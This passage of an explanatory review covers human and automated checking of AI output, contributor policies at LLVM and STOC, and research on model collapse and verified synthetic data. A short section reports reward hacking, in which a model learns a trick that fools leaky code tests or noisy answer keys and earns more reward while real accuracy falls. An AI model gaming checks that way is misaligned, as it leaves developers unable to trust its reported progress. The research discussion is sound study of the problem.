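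*Confirmation bias* (2025) tried showing people a model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong, but no more accurate overall.

Paying for accuracy didn't help in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. They offered half the annotators a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the annotators may already have been doing their best. Paying for each error found could encourage people to report errors that aren't there.

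Making corrections easier may be more promising. Beck and colleagues told some annotators to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Those annotators missed more errors, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. The researchers suggest having one group find errors and another fix them. An author working alone could instead mark every doubtful sentence before trying to fix any.

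Annotators who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall. People enthusiastic about AI are presumably more likely to publish AI drafts, so those who review the most may be among the less suitable reviewers.

Planting errors doesn't necessarily make people more alert. In the emissions test, half the annotators saw three wrong figures at the start and the other half saw three right ones, but the two groups did equally well afterwards. However, nobody had told the first group that its early figures were wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course that does give feedback. The course inserts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students learn to inspect and repair it, and the researchers followed students' reactions over 2,636 sessions.

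Planted errors can also be used to estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an editor secretly adds 20 errors to a long draft and the reviewer finds 15 of them, for an estimated catch rate of 75%. If the reviewer also finds six real errors, the draft probably had about 6/0.75 = 8 originally, so about two remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 53% to 89%. The method also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the editor planted only swapped digits, the estimate would be much too high for a reviewer who catches those but misses most errors of meaning.

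The evidence for giving reviewers less to check at once is only indirect. Singh and colleagues found that developers accepted more wrong changes in complex code, but complex code isn't necessarily long. LLVM, a large open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, considered a fixed limit. An early draft of its AI policy restricted newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, according to the website It's FOSS. The final version only advises them to start with small contributions that they fully understand.

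### Rules that ask for evidence of understanding

Because review is so unreliable, and outsiders can't see whether it happened, some institutions now ask people to show that they understand what they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, still allows authors to use AI, but will require a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

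A video is harder to fake than an author's statement that they have checked the paper, but the author could read out an explanation that a model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions.

Under LLVM's policy, contributors may use any tools they like, but the person who submits a change is always its author and is "fully accountable" for it. Contributors must read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it, and be able to answer questions about it during the review. They must also label changes that contain a lot of AI-generated material, and may not let an AI agent post to the project without human approval. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the project had seen a growing number of nuisance contributions written with AI during 2025.

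The policy's main test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. This is close to Gwern's objection to pasting raw output into a forum. If a change fails the test, maintainers can label it "extractive" and ask the contributor to make it smaller or more useful. If the contributor doesn't, the maintainers should ask the project's moderators or administrators to lock the conversation. A contributor could still pass the reviewers' questions to a chatbot and paste its replies, which the policy discourages but can't prevent.

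The preprint server arXiv will ban researchers for a year if they submit papers they haven't read, according to The Next Web, which expects the rule to catch only the most careless offenders.

These rules give people a reason to read what they submit, and they give everyone else someone to question. They don't guarantee that the work is correct, because people who understand a text can still miss its errors. The doctors in Biro's simulation could presumably have explained every reply they approved, including those with errors. LLVM's example of a good contribution had both an accountable author and a proof from Alive2, a program that checks whether changes to code preserve its meaning.

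## When checked synthetic data keeps models from degrading

Human and automated reviewers both let some errors through. A new model trained on what they accepted can learn those errors, and its own output may later become training data for another model. Researchers have studied what happens over many such rounds, with and without a check between them.

### How model collapse happens

In 2023, researchers announced on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that training on model output causes "irreversible defects", an effect they called model collapse. They suggested that a music model trained on Mozart would produce something more like Salieri, which the next model would then have to learn from. They asked Google's chatbot Bard for ideas for their paper's title and picked *The Curse of Recursion* from its five suggestions.

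The later journal version is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In its simplest set-up, a developer trains a model on human data, uses the model to generate a dataset of fixed size, trains the next model only on that dataset, and repeats the process.

Even if a model reproduced its training data's proportions perfectly, a finite sample of its output would leave out some rare items. If a fact makes up a share q of the data and the next dataset has M items, the chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − q)^M, or roughly exp(−qM), where qM is the expected number of copies.

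| Expected copies in the next dataset | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

An item that drops out never returns, because the next model has no example of it to learn from. "Once you don't sample, then they disappear," Yarin Gal, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM. More common items last longer, but their numbers also rise and fall by chance, so some become rare and then vanish too. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

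Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Real models also make errors because they can't represent their training data exactly and training doesn't always find the best fit. These errors don't depend on sample size, and they can add things the original data never contained.

To test this on text, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation of each passage, and these continuations became the next model's training data. Over the generations, the output contained more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also more oddities that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history.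 By generation 9, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original data into every round, performance got only slightly worse.

### Adding to old data instead of replacing it

Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared adding new data in each round with replacing the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The models got steadily worse at predicting real TinyStories text when the new stories replaced the old ones, but when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better.

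To see why, suppose each model fits a straight line to its data, and each new batch of data adds random error to the estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same squared error, so the total after n rounds is n times the first model's error. If the batches accumulate, the newest batch in round i is only 1/i of the data and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's error.

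Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the benefit. The researchers therefore considered a third arrangement, in which each model trains on a larger dataset than the last, all of it generated by the previous model. Round i then adds 1/i as much error as the first round, so the total keeps growing, but slowly.

| Round | Replace the data | Replace it with a larger set each time | Add to the old data |
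|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The language models followed the same pattern. In an image generator trained on faces, however, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in the language experiment. Although no person wrote them, the original stories kept later models stable because they stayed in the training set.

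In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the difference between replacing and accumulating data in three kinds of task, including language-model training. They also tested a compromise that may be closer to practice, in which all the data accumulate but each new model trains on a fixed-size subset. Performance then declined gradually.

*Position*, a review of 28 papers by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), identifies eight definitions of model collapse, and these differences can lead researchers to opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

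In their review, Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic collapse unlikely. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of rounds before only one item is left grows in proportion to the amount of data. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun. But rare items would disappear much sooner, and the researchers consider this loss a real threat, particularly to minority groups that appear in only a small part of the data. Several of the researchers also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their verdict isn't neutral, but Gal also told Communications of the ACM that collapse isn't an imminent disaster.

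Synthetic data can still do harm when a model avoids collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the accumulation results, since an error can stay below a fixed limit and still stop falling. Yunzhen Feng, who studies synthetic data at New York University, told *Communications of the ACM* that carelessly mixing real and synthetic data can mean paying for much more data and computing to reach the same performance.

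All these results concern unchecked output. Gal, like Gwern, expects that people's choices about what to post will improve the data. Whether this protects later models depends on how much of the bad material people remove.

### How accurate a check has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a small model to find the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true one. The model produced 50 candidate answers to each problem and ranked them by the probability it assigned to each. Its top choice was right 19.2% of the time, but at least one of the 50 was right 60.4% of the time. Choosing from 50 candidates was no better than producing only one, which was right 20.2% of the time.

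The researchers then trained new models on generated answers. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the original model had trained on, performed worse than the original. When a perfect check removed the wrong answers before training, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the original.

Few checks are perfect, so the paper also works out how good one needs to be. In its simplest case, each sample has one of two possible labels, and the generator gives the wrong one with probability p. The verifier keeps a share φ of the right samples and a share ψ of the wrong ones. These are the keep rate and the false-accept rate. With unlimited data, training succeeds if

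p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as requiring the kept samples to include more right labels than wrong ones. Of all samples, the verifier keeps a share (1 − p)φ that are right and pψ that are wrong. Setting the first larger than the second and rearranging gives the formula.

Suppose a generator is wrong 60% of the time and produces 1,000 samples, 400 right and 600 wrong. Three reviewers check them:

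| Reviewer | Right samples kept | Wrong samples kept | Highest error rate the check can handle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 400 | 600 | 50% | Fails |
| Keeps 95% of right and 80% of wrong samples | 380 | 480 | 54% | Fails |
| Keeps 95% of right and 20% of wrong samples | 380 | 120 | 83% | Succeeds |

The second reviewer's work barely changes the result, even if they read every sample. Training succeeds with this generator only if a reviewer who keeps 95% of the right samples lets through fewer than about 63% of the wrong ones. By the same formula, the people who checked science answers for Irons and colleagues could have handled a generator with an error rate of up to 78% with the full article, but only 62% with just a model's explanation.

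A check can also be worse than no review. If a reviewer accepts plausible mistakes more readily than surprising truths, ψ is larger than φ and the threshold falls below 50%.

The formula depends on several idealisations:

- The developer has unlimited synthetic data. This makes the result all or nothing, with perfect accuracy on one side of the threshold and none on the other.
- There are only two labels, so all wrong answers to a question agree with one another.
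- The verifier is equally accurate on both labels and judges every sample independently.
- Only the labels can be wrong, and the questions themselves are realistic.
- The developer trains once and adds no real data.
- The data form two simple clusters, which the model separates with a flat boundary.

With limited data, the change is less abrupt. In one simulation, a weakly checked dataset of around 10,000 samples gave better results than a larger one of the same quality.

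The eigenvalue experiment also departed from the formula. The researchers used checks that kept every right answer and a varying share of the wrong ones. New models began to beat the original when the formula's threshold reached about 65%, which means the checks let through 54% of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, but the generator was right 20% of the time, so its error rate was 80%. By these figures, training helped even though about two-thirds of the kept answers were wrong. This is probably because eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways, so the wrong answers don't all pull the model towards the same mistake, as they would with only two labels.

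### Why a stronger model can be a worse checker

Feng and colleagues also tested news summarisation, which has no single right answer. They trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise the whole collection. They compared four ways of choosing which of the model's summaries to train on.

The best method kept the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. Training on the top eighth gave better results than training on all the professional summaries. A developer who lacks human summaries can't use this method. The researchers also scored the results with the same measure of word overlap, which favours this method.

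Although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, it was hardly better than chance at choosing among Llama 2's. Llama 2 did better by keeping the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Feng and colleagues suggest that this favoured examples that were easy to learn from. The chosen examples also contained some new information, even though Llama 2 had selected them itself, because they included articles that hadn't been in its original training set.

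A verifier's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work. A developer needs to know how often the verifier accepts good and bad samples from the particular model being checked. The researchers estimated this before training, using a version of the threshold adapted to summaries, and the estimates correctly predicted which methods would work best.

### When the errors fall in one place

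An average false-accept rate can hide a reviewer's weakness in one subject. Suppose the third reviewer in the table lets through 20% of wrong samples because they know nothing about one subject, which accounts for a fifth of the questions. They accept every wrong answer on that subject and none elsewhere. Of the 200 samples on that subject, 120 are wrong and all of them pass, along with 76 of the 80 right ones. A model that learns each subject separately would do well on the other subjects but learn the wrong answers on this one, and the overall threshold of 83% would not reveal the problem.

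Automatic checks often make this sort of error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the test programs that developers use to check AI-written code. If the tests miss a case, they pass the same faulty solution every time, so the errors don't cancel out as random ones might. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines the consequences for reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded whenever its answer passes. Progress can stall if an easily learned trick fools the check, and if the trick also interferes with doing the task properly, the model's real performance eventually falls.

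These failures don't always happen. In the experiments on faulty code tests, models trained with incomplete tests still improved on their starting point, and the share of rewards given to wrong code stayed flat during training.

A check is worst when it shares the model's mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that used a model's wrong answers as the answer key. The model received 149% more reward than it did with correct answers, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Its accuracy fell, and it became more certain of its answers earlier in training. A developer who tracked only the reward would have thought training was going unusually well.

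This is why asking a model to check its own work is risky, despite Llama 2's success with summaries. Preferring probable outputs can remove accidental errors, but not those the model makes confidently and consistently.

### Many rounds with the same verifier

Feng's formula covers a single round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated rounds, in which a model generates data, a verifier filters it, and the model retrains on what is left. The verifier can be a person or a better model. It only has to answer yes or no to each sample, and it accepts those close enough to its own estimate of the truth.

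Filtering helps at first because it throws out samples that are far off, which makes the model's estimate less erratic. But each round also pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate. Leaving random error aside, a simple version of the rule is

next estimate = v + ρ × (current estimate − v)

where v is the verifier's estimate and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, the model starts at 7, and ρ is 0.5:

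| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.75 |
| After many rounds | 11 | 1 |

The model improves for two rounds, then gets worse until it has the verifier's error, though it is still better than it was at the start. A model that began at 10.5 would get worse from the first round, because it was already more accurate than its verifier. Only a verifier with no bias brings the model to the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up the process but doesn't change where the model ends up.

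Yi and colleagues tested checked synthetic data on a generator of handwritten digits that had trained on only 500 real images. In each round, a second model kept the 10% of new images that looked most real. After 40 rounds, the images were much clearer, while those from an unchecked generator had badly degraded. On a standard measure of image quality (lower is better), the checked generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real images.

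However, the best verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so the generator was indirectly gaining information from real data. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

The researchers also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that summarised news, keeping only the summaries closest to those written by people. Its scores rose and then levelled off. Without this filtering, they fluctuated around the starting level but didn't collapse. The mathematics covers only a simple regression with one true answer, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may not have one.

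*Grounded Scaling* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI agents' output is checked, the model collapses towards the verifier's habits rather than its own. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory of repeated selection, the model also ends up producing what the selectors most prefer. If a verifier tends to reject unusual but correct answers, those answers will become rarer, much as they do when nobody checks.

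### Why a stricter check can backfire

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, October 2026) assumes a verifier that knows the truth exactly and accepts any answer within a chosen distance of it. Even with this verifier, accepting only closer answers doesn't always produce a better model.

One reason is that a tighter limit leaves less data. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve centred on the truth, with a typical error of 1. Out of 1,000 answers, about 383 fall within 0.5 of the truth, 80 within 0.1 and only 8 within 0.01. Those eight are very accurate, but they are too few for a model to learn much from. In the analysis, this can raise the error when developers update only some of a model's parameters, a common way to save computing. As the limit tightens, the error first falls and then rises.

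The analysis also finds that some randomness in the generated answers helps. If the right answer is 10 and the verifier accepts anything within 0.5 of it, a model that always answers 9 never produces an acceptable answer and learns nothing. If its answers vary around 9, some will land between 9.5 and 10.5, and training on those moves the model toward 10. If they vary too much, few will pass.

When a developer updates all the parameters and repeats the process, a strict enough check reduces the original error by a roughly constant factor each time. This fits the results of Yi and colleagues for an unbiased verifier. Sheen and Zhou assume a perfect verifier, which suits arithmetic or a formal proof much better than an essay. Their analysis can't show how strict an unreliable reviewer should be.

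### When models train on each other's output

In all these experiments, a model trains on its own output or that of a single predecessor. But reviewed text from one company's model can end up in another company's training data through the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* examines two models that are each repeatedly retrained on a mixture of real data, their own output and the other model's output.

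In the main experiment, both models generated small pictures. A program stood in for each model's users and chose pictures by hue, preferring warm colours for the first model and cool colours for the second. Each model's training data was half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated pictures per round to the first model's data, which raised the curated share from 50% to 60%.

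The extra curation brought the first model closer to its users' taste when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the second model, but could move it further away when the share was higher. Many of the added pictures had come from a model that was learning to make cool ones, and some had been chosen because they were cool. When both models relied heavily on each other, neither produced many pictures that its own users liked, and extra curation made little difference.

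The paper shows that conflicting tastes aren't the only cause. In a mathematical simulation, curating the first model's data pushed the second in a direction its users favoured. But when the models influenced each other strongly, the final result was worse for those users. Each model's changes altered the other's training data, and the effects that came back could outweigh the original push.

If each round includes enough real data, the two models settle into a stable state. Their alignment with users then differs from that of models trained only on real data by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

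Curation can also have no visible effect when the curated text comes from a different kind of task. In another test, one language model summarised long articles and a second paraphrased short passages. Each trained only on the other's data, and their scores on their own tasks hardly changed. Similarly, a developer whose model summarises legal documents may gain little from holiday advice that other people have carefully reviewed.

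### Where to draw the line

None of these results supports the common practice of sorting synthetic data by whether a person reviewed it. Feng's formula has no term for who or what did the checking. A reliable program can make a poor generator's output useful. Review by a person who approves everything has the same effect as no check.

Whether checked synthetic data keeps a model from degrading depends on the verifier's accuracy and independence. An accurate verifier accepts right samples much more often than wrong ones, and an independent one makes mistakes that don't coincide with the generator's or gather in one subject. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who knows nothing about one subject can still be accurate on average. Independence alone isn't enough either, because a coin toss is independent but keeps half the right samples and half the wrong ones.

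People can meet this standard, but reviewers who lean towards the model's answer are less independent than those who look up the answer separately. Reviewers who consult the same model are hardly independent at all.

A developer can measure much of this without knowing who reviewed the data. For example, trusted experts can check a random sample of what the verifier accepted and rejected, broken down by subject. For articles collected from the web, the rejected drafts are missing, but the experts can still estimate how many errors remain in the published ones. This is the relevant number in Feng's formula because the threshold depends on whether right samples outnumber wrong ones after the check.

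Careful checking doesn't have to cover everything. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) borrow from boosting, a method that builds an accurate system out of weak ones by concentrating on the cases they get wrong. In their experiments, models improved more when the researchers focused their labelling on the hardest examples. Xu and colleagues similarly got more out of a small amount of human labelling by sending people the doubtful cases.
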